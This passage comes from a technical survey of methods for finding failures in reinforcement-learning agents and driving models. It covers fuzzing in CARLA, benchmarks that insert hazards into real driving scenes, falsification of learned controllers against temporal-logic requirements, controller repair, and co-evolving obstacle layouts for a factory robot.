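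Such losses could be larger in a guided search than the 2.5% suggests, because the search moves towards difficult traffic where CaRL is also more likely to fail. The published tables do not show how many tests the rule removed. Chance can also affect the result. Mazouni and Gotlieb found no way to fix the directions that other vehicles take at CARLA's junctions, so the second agent may meet easier traffic. Repeating each failing test several times with both agents would reduce the effect of chance.

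### Measuring the variety of failures

MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but its failing drives fell into only two groups in every run, while those from random testing fell into about six. Its starting configurations were slightly more varied than those from random testing, with four groups instead of two, so different starts evidently led to much the same crash.

Kang and colleagues grouped the drives with the procedure that Bartlett and colleagues used for parking. It compresses each drive into a few numbers, clusters them, and chooses the number of clusters by how well they separate. The procedure can't choose fewer than two clusters, and no method scored below 2 on any task, so a score of 2 may only mean that it found no clear structure. To check whether the groups were meaningful, Kang and colleagues examined four falls of the walking robot. The two from one group were forward falls at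 low speed, and the two from another were backward falls. These examples are encouraging, but four are too few to show that each group corresponds to one fault.

Other measures can favour different methods. He et al. divide the range of every variable into equal parts and count how many of the cells contain a crash. In CARLA, with five parts per variable, CureFuzz filled 10 cells and MDPFuzz 9. With 100 parts, the figures were 89 and 30. CureFuzz looks three times as good on the finer grid, but that grid also counts slight variations of one crash as separate kinds. CureFuzz had also found more than twice as many crashes as MDPFuzz, and more crashes fill more cells even if they have the same cause.

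*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* counts the failure cells filled in its behaviour grid and also measures how far apart the final states of failed episodes are. For the spacecraft, MAP-Elites filled almost three times as many failure cells as random testing, but the final states were up to 30% closer together. This is probably because the craft first touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. An engineer might count these failures as one fault if the slide needs repair, or as several if the landing does.

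### Retraining and crash warnings

A varied set of failures should be more useful for repairing an agent. Kang and colleagues tested this on the walking robot, because retraining the CARLA agent would have taken over a month. They mixed 10,000 steps from crashes with 90,000 ordinary steps and sampled the crash steps ten times as heavily during retraining. They retrained the agent separately on the crashes from each method, then ran all six methods on each retrained agent. They also repeated 1,000 random tests, 16 of which the original agent had failed.

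| Source of the crashes | Change in crashes found by the same method | Change found by random testing | Change found by MDPFuzz | Failures in 1,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | −42% | +15% | +31% | 19 |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | −20% | 13 |
| Diffusion-based generator | −14% | +28% | +15% | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | −7% | 16 |
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | −24% | 26 |
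| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | +26% | 17 |

When each retrained agent was tested again with the method that had supplied its crashes, quality-diversity search gave the best repair. But random testing and MDPFuzz both found more crashes in that agent than they had before retraining. Retraining had removed the failures that quality-diversity search tends to find and introduced others. In the 1,000 random tests, the agent's failures rose from 16 to 19. It now passed 12 of the tests it had failed before, but it failed 15 that it had passed.

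Only retraining on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz reduced the number of crashes found by all six methods, although SeqDivFuzz had found just 85 before retraining. This supports the idea that variety matters more than number, but the evidence is weak. The paper does not report how much results vary between repeated retrainings, and the last column sometimes contradicts the one for random testing. For example, after retraining on crashes found by random testing, 12 hours of random testing found 8% fewer crashes, but failures in the fixed set of 1,000 tests rose from 16 to 26. The mixed results also cast doubt on earlier repairs that were checked with only one fuzzer. Pang and colleagues had used retraining to reduce the crashes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system from 139 to 29, but they used MDPFuzz for both counts.

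Kang and colleagues also trained networks to recognise when the walking robot is about to crash. Each network receives 25 steps of observations and actions. When the networks were trained on crashes from one method and tested on those from any other, they were 93% to 100% accurate and raised false alarms on at most about 5% of safe samples. A network that never gave a warning would have been 70% accurate, because 70% of the samples were safe.

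This is weaker evidence of early warning than it seems, because the crash samples come from the last 25 steps before the fall, when the robot may already be toppling. The safe samples come from random points in successful runs. The networks may therefore have learned to recognise a falling robot, which would also explain why they work equally well on crashes from every fuzzer. SMARLA, the monitor from the cart-pole experiments, passed a harder test because it gave its warnings from the beginning of each episode.

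### Hazards added to real driving scenes

CARLA's camera images are computer-generated, so it is a poor place to test driving models trained on real video, which may fail only because the images look unfamiliar. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, November 2026) instead inserts hazards into real recordings. It is a benchmark, not a search. It places the hazards by a fixed rule and does not use a model's results to choose the next scene. Every model can therefore face the same hazards, but the tests do not target a particular model's weaknesses.

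The rule puts a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car at the point that the recording car's front bumper reached 0.5 to 2 seconds later. The edited images differ from the originals only in the object and its shadow. Each model plans the next four seconds once with the object visible and once without it. The benchmark checks both plans for collisions with the object, and the difference in collisions shows how much seeing the object helped.

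Theodoridis and colleagues tested six current models built on networks pretrained on images and text or on video. For four of them, showing them a pedestrian almost never raised the share of safe plans by more than one percentage point. The best result came from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead. Its share of safe plans rose by 36 percentage points, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. Excluding scenes where even full braking would have been too late barely changed the results.

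Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2, write out their reasoning before they plan. When a pedestrian was in the way, the text usually mentioned the person and called for slowing down or stopping, but the planned path mostly included too little braking. In these cases, the fault is in the step from recognising the hazard to acting on it.

Training for higher benchmark scores did not help. A model called ReCogDrive was trained in three stages, ending with reinforcement learning. Its score on ordinary driving rose from 84 to 91, but at speeds below 20 km/h, the benefit of seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead fell from 10 percentage points to 3.

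The researchers then tried to teach braking to the version of ReCogDrive from before the reinforcement learning stage. Reinforcement learning was unpromising because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries. When they sampled 32 plans for each of 300 dangerous scenes, they found that training would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3% of the scenes. They therefore trained the model on examples of correct braking. After 276 training steps, the benefit of seeing a hazard, averaged over all objects and distances, rose from 0.5 to 41 percentage points, while the score on ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also braked for animals, which the training scenes had not included. The benchmark scores a single plan per scene, so it does not show whether any of these models would have braked a moment later, when they planned again.

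## Cruise control and a chemical reactor: searching for broken requirements

The fuzzers compared in CARLA looked for crashes and missed destinations, which a simulator can detect directly. Industrial requirements often involve timing as well. For example, the pressure in a steam condenser may swing when the steam flow changes but must settle near its target by a set time. Falsification expresses such a requirement as a formula and searches for an input that makes the system violate it. Engineers first used the method on conventional control software. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it also works on controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

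### Nine industrial models

Song and colleagues collected nine models built in Simulink, a modelling environment widely used in industry. Each model came with a conventional controller, and the researchers trained replacements with several reinforcement learning algorithms. The models include driving assistants, engine fuel control, a wind turbine and a rocket landing.

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set, unless the car in front is too close, in which case it keeps a safe distance. A test sets how the car in front accelerates and brakes. The conventional controller uses model predictive control, which predicts the motion of both cars over a short period and chooses the best acceleration. The learned controller received a reward for approaching the set speed and a penalty for getting too close to the car in front.

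Two of the models, an exothermic reactor and a steam condenser, come from the process industry. The reaction in an exothermic reactor gives off heat, which speeds up the reaction, so a small error can grow quickly. The reactor's controller must move it from one conversion rate to another. In the steam condenser, cooling water turns steam back into liquid inside a sealed vessel. The controller adjusts the flow of cooling water to hold the pressure at its target while the test varies the flow of steam. The conventional condenser controller is a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change.

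### Requirements with time limits

Signal temporal logic is a notation that adds time limits to ordinary comparisons. The symbol □ with an interval means a condition holds at every moment in that interval, and ◇ means it holds at some moment. The table gives the main safety requirement for each of the three systems, where *e* is the distance from the target.

| System | Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
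| Cruise control | □[0, 50] (gap ≥ safe distance) | The gap never falls below the safe distance in 50 seconds |
| Chemical reactor | □[25, 30] (−0.5 ≤ *e* ≤ 0.5) | The reactor stays within 0.5 of its target from time 25 to 30 |
| Steam condenser | □[30, 35] (−0.5 ≤ *e* ≤ 0.5) | The pressure stays within 0.5 of its target from time 30 to 35 |

The requirement applies only during the chosen interval, so a violent swing in the reactor at time 10 would not break it. A real plant would need another requirement for the transition itself.

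A car that never moves can also keep a safe distance, so Song and colleagues added the requirement ◇[0, 50] (speed ≥ 1), which means that the car must reach a speed of at least 1 at some time between 0 and 50. The symbols can also be nested. For example, in another cruise-control requirement, whenever the gap shrinks to less than 0.2 above the safe distance, the controller must restore that margin within one second.

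### Computing a robustness value

The usual fitness function in falsification is the robustness value ρ, which is positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't. For a simple comparison such as gap ≥ safe distance, the value at each moment is the difference between the two sides. A few rules extend this to longer formulas:

$$\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi) = \min_{a \le t \le b} \rho(\varphi, t) \qquad \rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi) = \max_{a \le t \le b} \rho(\varphi, t)$$

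$$\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1), \rho(\varphi_2)\big) \qquad \rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". "Always" takes the minimum because a single bad moment breaks the requirement, while "eventually" takes the maximum because the requirement only has to be met once.

In the following invented run, the car in front slows down and the learned controller brakes late. The safe distance is 10 metres plus one metre for every metre per second of the controlled car's speed.

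| Time | Gap | Speed | Safe distance | Margin | Smallest margin so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 25 m/s | 35 m | 5 m | 5 m |
| 1 s | 39 m | 25 m/s | 35 m | 4 m | 4 m |
| 2 s | 36 m | 24 m/s | 34 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| 3 s | 31 m | 22 m/s | 32 m | −1 m | −1 m |
| 4 s | 28 m | 17 m/s | 27 m | 1 m | −1 m |

The robustness of the run is −1 metre. It turned negative at 3 seconds, and the recovery a second later did not change it. The cars were still 31 metres apart when it turned negative, so this failure was not close to a collision.

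### The falsification loop

An input signal such as the acceleration of the car in front has a value at every instant, which is too much for a search to choose freely. Falsification tools therefore choose the values at a few control points and fill in the rest. The loop then has four steps:

1. The search proposes values for the control points.
2. The simulator runs the controller with the resulting input signal.
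3. A monitor computes the robustness value of the run.
4. If the value is negative, the search stops and reports the input. Otherwise it uses the value to choose the next proposal, until it has used up its test budget.

Song and colleagues used two established toolboxes, Breach and S-TaLiRo, with two search methods each. In Breach, Global Nelder–Mead keeps a small group of tests and replaces the worst one, while CMA-ES draws new tests around the best ones and adjusts how widely it spreads them. In S-TaLiRo, SOAR restarts the search when progress stalls. S-TaLiRo's other method, simulated annealing, resembles hill climbing but sometimes accepts a worse test, which helps it leave a dead end. If a change raises the robustness by Δ, the method accepts it with probability

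$$P = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where the temperature *T* falls as the search goes on. At *T* = 2, the method accepts a rise of 1 in 61% of cases. At *T* = 0.5, it does so in only 14%.

### Learned and conventional controllers compared

Song and colleagues first ran each controller on 100 random input signals. The conventional controllers met the main safety requirement at least as well as the learned ones in seven of the nine systems. The exceptions were the condenser and a water tank, where the PID controllers overshot their targets. The learned controllers did worse in automatic parking and the wind turbine. The researchers suggest that a single learned controller has trouble handling several outputs or requirements at once, because a reward for some can overshadow the others.

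They then searched for violations of the main safety requirement. Each method ran 30 searches on each controller, with up to 300 simulations per search. The table shows how many of the 30 searches succeeded. It includes fuel control, where the controller must keep an engine's air-to-fuel ratio within 20% of its target. DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and A2C are the algorithms used to train the learned controllers.

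| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
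| Reactor, conventional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Reactor, each of three learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Condenser, conventional | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Condenser, each of three learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In cruise control, the training algorithm made a large difference. Across the four methods, 2 of 120 searches made the DDPG controller break a requirement, compared with 41 for the TD3 controller and 21 for the conventional one.

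In the two process systems, the learned controllers never broke the requirement and the conventional ones almost always did. This is weaker evidence for learned control than it seems, because the conventional condenser controller was probably a poor match for the requirement. It failed in the first simulation of every search, and an engineer would retune it before using it in a plant. In automatic parking, by contrast, both learned controllers failed in the first simulation of every search, and no search made the conventional one fail.

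### Weak searches or sound controllers

Song and colleagues concluded that existing falsification tools are not effective enough on learned controllers. Their main argument is that each of the four methods failed completely on at least one system that another method could break. That is true, but methods also fail this way on conventional controllers. Neither method in Breach ever broke the conventional fuel controller, while both methods in S-TaLiRo did so in about a third of their searches. The comparison shows that no single method is enough for either kind of controller.

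The zeros for the learned reactor controllers are harder to interpret. For each controller, 120 searches, or about 36,000 simulations, found no violations. Either the controllers meet the requirement for every permitted input, or the searches missed the violations, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The DDPG cruise controller is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, because two searches made it break its requirement and the other 118 failed to find a violation.

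Later results confirm that a search can find no violations even when one exists. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) lists the results of ARCH-COMP 2025, an annual comparison of falsification tools. One task is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier inputs. Random testing found no violation in ten searches of up to 1,500 simulations each. The tool FReaK found one in each of its ten searches, after an average of 45 simulations.

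### Flat and misleading robustness values

One way the robustness value can fail to guide a search is by staying the same when the input changes. For example, ARCH-COMP includes requirements on which gear an automatic transmission selects. Gears are whole numbers, so the robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5, and most changes to the input do not affect it. Random testing broke one of these requirements in one of ten searches and another in three of ten, after more than 900 simulations. FReaK broke both in every search, after fewer than 10 simulations on average. It fits a linear model to past runs and then calculates which input gives the lowest robustness in that model, so it does not have to search step by step through inputs that all have the same robustness.

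The time interval can have a similar effect. In the reactor, the robustness depends only on the error between times 25 and 30. If a controller settles well before then, most inputs may produce nearly the same robustness, even if some caused much larger swings earlier.

A low robustness value can also be misleading. One cruise controller might always stay exactly one metre above the safe distance. Another might usually leave 20 metres to spare but react too late when the car in front brakes twice in quick succession. The first controller has lower robustness in ordinary tests, although only the second has a fault. In a search on the second controller, robustness stays high until the search tries an input close to the double braking.

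Combined requirements create a problem of scale. Suppose the cruise controller must keep its distance and also stay below 30 m/s. In a run where the car reaches 29.5 m/s and never has less than 10 metres to spare, the margins are 0.5 and 10, and the robustness of the combination is the smaller one, 0.5. If the search then finds an input that cuts the distance margin to 3 metres, the robustness stays at 0.5 and does not reflect the progress towards a violation. The tool ForeSee avoids this by measuring only some parts of the formula as numbers and checking the others as true or false. It uses a tree search to select which parts to measure.

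Comparing search methods also requires controllers that fail neither too often nor too rarely, such as those for cruise control. Any method succeeds at once on a controller that fails on almost every input, as the conventional condenser controller does. If a controller almost never fails, 300 simulations may not come close to a violation, and every method scores zero.

### Newer falsification methods

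Most falsification tools choose the whole input before the run begins. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a second agent to do the testing. It observes the system during the run and chooses the next input accordingly. At each step it receives the reward

$$r = e^{-\rho} - 1$$

which is close to −1 when the margin is large and grows quickly once the margin turns negative. In one task, the agent had to make a car with an automatic transmission exceed a speed limit. With up to 200 simulations per search, the better of two learning algorithms succeeded in all 20 searches, while simulated annealing and another conventional method never did. On a requirement about gear changes, however, the same learning algorithm succeeded in only 10% of searches, compared with 85% for the better conventional method.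 Its tests used a conventional transmission model, so they do not show how well it would do against a learned controller.

FalsifAI, which some of the researchers behind the 2022 benchmark helped develop, uses activity inside the controller's neural network to guide its search. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), it has two loops. The outer loop keeps a queue of inputs and gives priority to those that produce new patterns of network activation over time. The inner loop makes small changes to a promising input to lower its robustness. The activation patterns give the search a second signal when robustness barely changes between inputs, but a new pattern may not bring the system closer to a violation.

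Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, tried to reduce the computing time. In a simple self-driving task, they found that running the neural network took 79% of the time of a falsification search. Their tool, Synthify, replaces the network with a short formula that imitates it. For the self-driving task, the formula was

$$\delta = 0.207\,\eta - 0.313\,d - 0.272$$

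where δ is the steering command, η the angle between the car and the road, and *d* the distance from the centre line. When the search finds a violation with the formula, Synthify repeats the run with the real network. If the violation disappears, Synthify adjusts the formula to match the network better on that input.

Synthify also splits a combined requirement into its parts and works on one at a time, usually picking a part at random and otherwise the one with the lowest robustness so far. Without this split, a search tends to break the easiest part repeatedly. In the self-driving task, 50 searches with PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, broke only the two limits on the car's angle and never the two on its distance from the centre.

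On eight systems with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, every Synthify search found a violation, compared with 54.5% of PSY-TaLiRo searches. Synthify's violations covered 84% of the parts of each requirement on average, compared with 35% for PSY-TaLiRo. When Shi and colleagues removed the formula, Synthify's success rate fell to 52%. When they removed the selection of parts, the success rate stayed at 100% but the coverage fell to 46%. The formula therefore helps find violations as well as saving time, perhaps because a linear controller responds more smoothly to changes in the input, which makes the search easier. The researchers had left out seven other systems because their controllers had never broken a requirement in earlier experiments, so the results provide little evidence about controllers that rarely fail.

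In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model as the search method. They gave the model the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of the last ten tests, and it proposed the next test. They also gave it the time when robustness was lowest, which would be 3 seconds in the invented cruise-control run. One requirement was that a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Random testing never found a violation, but the small model gpt-5-mini found one on its first attempt in every search by choosing full throttle and no brake.

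The names accounted for much of the difference. A still smaller model given only numbered inputs needed 25 simulations on average for this requirement and failed in one search out of ten. With the names and the requirement, it needed 1.4 on average and never failed.

The language model ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements. But only four of the 21 involve a neural-network controller, and it came first on one of those. On another, it succeeded in one of ten searches, while random testing succeeded in all ten after an average of 39 simulations. It never broke the condenser requirement. To save money, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues limited it to 100 simulations per search, while the other tools had 1,500. But FReaK needed fewer than 50 on average for each of the three neural-network requirements where it beat the language model. FReaK broke all four neural-network requirements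 in every search, which makes it the strongest of these tools for learned controllers.

### Combining a learned and a conventional controller

Learned and conventional controllers fail in different situations, so a system that uses both might be safer than either. Song and colleagues tried three ways of combining them. One averages the two outputs. Another switches between the controllers at random, either every 0.1 seconds or every second. The third follows a rule designed for the system, such as giving control to the controller that recovers faster whenever the error is large. The table shows how many of 120 searches, 30 for each of the four methods, found a violation of the main safety requirement.

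| Controller | Cruise control | Fuel control | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional alone | 21 | 20 | 118 |
| Learned alone | 2 to 41 | 0 to 40 | 0 |
| Average of both | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Random switching every 0.1 s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random switching every second | 5 | 59 | 90 |
| Switching by rule | 13 | 0 | 25 |

The falsification results don't support Song and colleagues' recommendation to switch by rule, although this method did well on their other measures, such as the average error in cruise control. In cruise control, switching by rule was the easiest combination to break. In the reactor, it failed in 25 searches, while the learned controllers alone never failed. The handover may be the cause, since it can leave a controller in a state it would not have reached by itself. Averaging and very fast random switching have similar effects to each other, because the plant responds too slowly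 to follow each change, and both were hard to break in all three systems.

### Training on the violations

Falsification can also improve a controller while it is still learning. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a braking assistant and a cruise controller on recorded traffic from German motorways. After an initial training period, they regularly ran S-TaLiRo on the current policy to find movements of the car in front that caused a collision or made the agent drive backwards, then continued training on those movements.

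To keep the task possible, they started the two cars at least a safe distance apart:

$$s_{safe} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2a_{max}} + v_f\,\delta$$

Here *v_f* and *v_l* are the speeds of the following and leading cars, *a_max* is the maximum braking of both cars, 10 m/s², and δ is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If the agent drives at 25 m/s and the car in front at 15 m/s, the safe distance is 27.5 metres. At that distance, an agent that brakes fully after 0.3 seconds can always avoid a collision, so a crash is the agent's fault.

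The researchers compared this method with ordinary training and with training against a second agent that learns to lower the first one's reward. The table shows the average share of 28,037 unseen traffic recordings that ended in a collision.

| Training | Braking assistant | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 4.59% | 0.24% |
| With a second, opposing agent | 2.70% | 0.17% |
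| With falsification | 0.015% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues explain that the opposing agent looks for low-reward situations, which are not always dangerous, whereas falsification searches directly for violations. The improvement is large, but they measured it only on recorded and random traffic. They did not report a new search against the finished controllers, which would be a harder test.

### Repairing a finished controller

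*AutoRepair* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) repairs a controller after training. Its controllers learned from examples of good control, not by reinforcement learning, but the method could in principle repair either kind. It starts from a run that breaks the requirement and uses a genetic algorithm to search for changes to the controller's outputs that restore the safety margin while staying as close as possible to the original outputs. In the invented cruise-control run, the violation occurs at 3 seconds, so the change has to begin by then, and it would probably make the car brake about a second earlier. *AutoRepair* then adds the corrected run to the training data and retrains the network.

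The search usually finds several possible corrections, and Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one. The table shows the share of 1,000 new random runs that met the requirement.

| Controller | Before repair | Smallest safety margin | Smallest change | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
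| Fuel control 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |

For every controller, at least one choice improved safety and at least one reduced it. The choice that helped the second cruise controller most made the first one much worse. A tester would therefore have to try all three and test each result on new runs, which takes a lot of computing. For the second cruise controller, Lyu and colleagues corrected 1,800 unsafe runs at about nine minutes each, or more than 11 days on one machine.

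Retraining can also introduce new failures, as it did in the walking robot. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with ReachECO, a method published in November. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take the same action everywhere in a cell. ReachECO overestimates the set of states that the system could reach from the permitted starting states, so that it doesn't miss any. If the set includes an unsafe state, the method looks for a different action in the cell just before it.

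Often that is too late, because a car close to an obstacle may already be moving too fast to stop. ReachECO then keeps going back one step at a time until it finds an action after which the system can stay safe whatever state it reaches next. It changes only the actions of the affected cells. If two repairs require different actions in the same cell, the method has to find another combination.

Kresse and colleagues used ReachECO to repair unsafe controllers for cruise control and two other tasks. A successful repair comes with a proof that the controller meets the requirement from every permitted starting state over the analysed time span, which a series of passed tests does not provide. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the system, so it is only as reliable as that model. The method also needs a controller made of cells, so it cannot repair ordinary neural networks like those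 in the 2022 benchmark. Because it overestimates the reachable states, it sometimes fails to repair a controller that could have been repaired.

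## Factory transport robots: evolving obstacles and failing teammates

Wang, Nair and Althoff ran falsification during training, so their braking assistant learned from the collisions the search found. Researchers at LMU Munich and Siemens took a similar approach with a robot that carries items around a factory. In *Scenario Co-Evolution for Reinforcement Learning on a Grid World Smart Factory Domain* (2019), Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to place obstacles in the robot's way while it was still learning, and trained it on the layouts it handled worst. They call this scenario co-evolution because the robot and its tests develop together. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues had already argued in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (2018) that if a system keeps changing its behaviour, its tests have to change too, or they may miss new faults.

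### Four obstacles on a grid

The factory is a grid of 7 by 8 cells. Five workstations of three types stand in fixed places, and five items wait at them. Each item must go to between one and three other workstations in a set order. The robot starts every episode in the same cell and observes the whole grid. At each step it moves one cell, picks up an item or puts one down. Only the positions of four obstacles change between episodes.

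With 56 cells to choose from, there are 56⁴, or 9,834,496, ways to write down four positions. Many of these describe the same layout, because swapping two obstacles changes nothing. Obstacles also cannot stand on a workstation or on the robot's starting cell, which leaves 50 cells. If no two obstacles share a cell, the number of layouts is

$$\binom{50}{4} = \frac{50 \cdot 49 \cdot 48 \cdot 47}{4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1} = 230{,}300$$

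and leaving out the unsolvable ones lowers it a little further.

The simulation contains no randomness, so a tester could run the trained robot once in every layout. At a tenth of a second per episode, this would take less than six and a half hours and give the exact failure rate. It would also show what share of the failing layouts the search by Gabor and colleagues could find, but they did not report such a test. Larger factories do need a search, because twenty obstacles on a grid of 1,000 cells allow more than 10⁴¹ layouts.

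### Excluding unsolvable layouts

A search for low rewards would soon produce layouts that no robot could solve. The starting cell has four neighbours, so four obstacles are enough to wall the robot in. Gabor and colleagues therefore excluded layouts that enclose the robot or a workstation from both the genetic search and the random layouts they used for comparison.

A flood fill is a standard way to check whether the task can be completed. It marks the starting cell, then every free cell next to a marked one, until none are left. The robot handles items from a neighbouring cell, so it can finish the job if every workstation has at least one marked neighbour. In this grid, passing the check proves that a solution exists, whether or not any trained agent can find it. The second driving agent in the CARLA comparison could show that a task was possible only by completing it.

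### Low reward: a hazard or a slow route

The genetic algorithm uses the robot's total reward in an episode as its fitness function and searches for the lowest value, as STARLA does with one of its three scores. The table lists the reward for each action.

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Move to a free cell | −1 |
| Move into an obstacle, a workstation or the edge of the grid (the robot stays where it is) | −100 |
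| Correct pick-up or placement | +100 |
| Incorrect pick-up or placement | −50 |

Suppose the five items need ten processing steps in total. Each step takes one pick-up and one placement, so a robot that finishes the job earns 2,000 points, minus one for each move. An obstacle that forces a detour of 20 cells lowers the score by only 20 points. A perfect robot would therefore score almost the same in every solvable layout, and a score hundreds of points lower has to come from the robot's own errors. In the parking example, by contrast, a narrow gap reduced the clearance for even a good driver.

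So a very low reward is good evidence of a fault in this task, but reward does not rank the failures sensibly. The robot's network sees only the current state of the grid, and a bump leaves that state unchanged. If the robot always takes its highest-rated action, it will therefore repeat the same bump until the episode ends, losing 10,000 points over 100 remaining steps. Over the same number of steps, a robot that keeps trying to put an item down in the wrong place loses 5,000, and one that moves back and forth between two free cells loses 100. None of the three finishes the job, but the search strongly favors layouts that cause bumping.

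A failure can even earn more reward than a success. A robot that completes nine of the ten processing steps in 50 moves and then paces for 100 steps scores 1,650. A robot that completes all ten in 60 moves but bumps into obstacles four times scores 1,540. The Munich group makes the same distinction in *The scenario coevolution paradigm* (2020), where the network is trained to raise its average score but the user only cares how often it finishes every item. A tester could keep the reward as the fitness function and use complete delivery as the oracle.

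Neither measure reflects much about harm. A bump deducts 100 points whether the obstacle stands for a pallet or a person, and the grid has no speeds or forces. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, used separate penalties for delay and unsafe behaviour in a related factory simulation with several agents. Their full reward scheme gives one point for each finished task and deducts 0.1 for each step, 0.4 for a collision between agents and 1.0 for moving during an emergency stop. An agent that ignores the emergency signal once loses as much reward as one that takes ten extra steps. Ritz and colleagues also counted the violations separately from the time taken. A search for hazards could use these counts as its fitness function, so that it would not favour routes just for being slow.

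### Evolving the layouts during training

Training alternates between the robot and the genetic algorithm:

1. The algorithm starts with 500 random layouts and evolves them towards low reward.
2. The robot trains for one episode on each of the 500 layouts.
3. The algorithm evolves the layouts for another 500 generations against the improved robot.
4. The robot trains on the new layouts, and the cycle continues.

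To choose a parent, the algorithm draws 250 of the 500 layouts at random and takes the one with the lowest reward. A child takes each obstacle's position from one of its two parents. Mutation, at a rate of 1%, moves one obstacle by one cell. The algorithm then keeps the best 500 layouts among parents and children.

This selection strongly favors the hardest layouts. The hardest one has a 50% chance of being in any draw of 250, and at least one of the three hardest appears about 88% of the time. Nearly all parents therefore come from a handful of layouts, and the population can fill up with closely related ones. To counteract this, the algorithm adds random layouts at a rate of 3%.

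Gabor and colleagues compared the co-evolved robot with one trained only on random layouts. They tested both on 1,000 random layouts at regular points during 10,000 training episodes. The co-evolved robot scored higher on average and finished the job in more layouts. It stayed only slightly ahead when both had the same computing time, up to about 14 hours, and that comparison shows single runs. With 5 or 10 generations of evolution per round, the robot did about as well as one trained on random layouts, while 25 or 50 were enough to give it an advantage.

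The researchers call the improvement on ordinary layouts an exam effect, meaning that a robot that can solve hard layouts can usually solve easy ones too. In the fuzzing comparison, retraining the walking robot had often replaced old failures with new ones. Co-evolution may avoid some of this because it searches again after every round of training, so the next 500 layouts can reveal a new fault.

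The evolved layouts are a poor final test because the robot has trained on them. *The scenario coevolution paradigm* recommends keeping the final tests as separate as possible from the ones that evolve during development.

### Whether hard layouts defeat another agent

The genetic algorithm's layouts are of little use for testing other robots if they only exploit weaknesses specific to one robot. Gabor and colleagues took the 100 hardest layouts from a co-evolution run and tested them on the robot that had trained on random layouts, which had played no part in creating them. It scored below zero much more often than on 100 random layouts, and some of its scores were extremely low. It did not finish the job in any run with a negative score.

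The hard layouts evidently transferred to a second agent. But the two robots differed only in the layouts they had trained on, so the result does not show whether a robot with a different network or learning algorithm would also fail. It also does not show how many different faults the layouts reveal, since after such severe selection the 100 hardest could be small variations on one blocked passage. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They note that obstacles can cause trouble by crowding the robot, blocking a workstation or standing where most routes cross, and suggest that the population should represent all of these.

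Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, turned transfer into a selection rule. They run every candidate test *x* with *m* different policies and score it by the share that fail, provided at least one succeeds:

$$\text{difficulty}(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{number of policies that fail}}{m} & \text{if at least one policy passes} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if all fail} \end{cases}$$

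A layout in which four of five policies fail scores 0.8. The method also groups the tests by the behaviour they cause and keeps only the most difficult test in each group, so the collection doesn't fill with versions of the same blocked passage. In four benchmark tasks, these tests exposed more weaknesses than tests selected with a single policy.

A test that all five policies fail scores zero, because it may be unsolvable. In the factory grid, a flood fill can prove that a layout is solvable, so this rule would discard the most interesting layouts, those that are solvable but that every robot fails. The rule suits tasks where no such proof is available.

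The factory results come from a single small grid without randomness. Gabor and colleagues list other tasks and random events as open questions, and they are also unsure how to search when several things vary at once, such as obstacles and faulty items. In a real factory, other vehicles move while the robot drives, so it may succeed on a layout once and fail on the same layout the next time.

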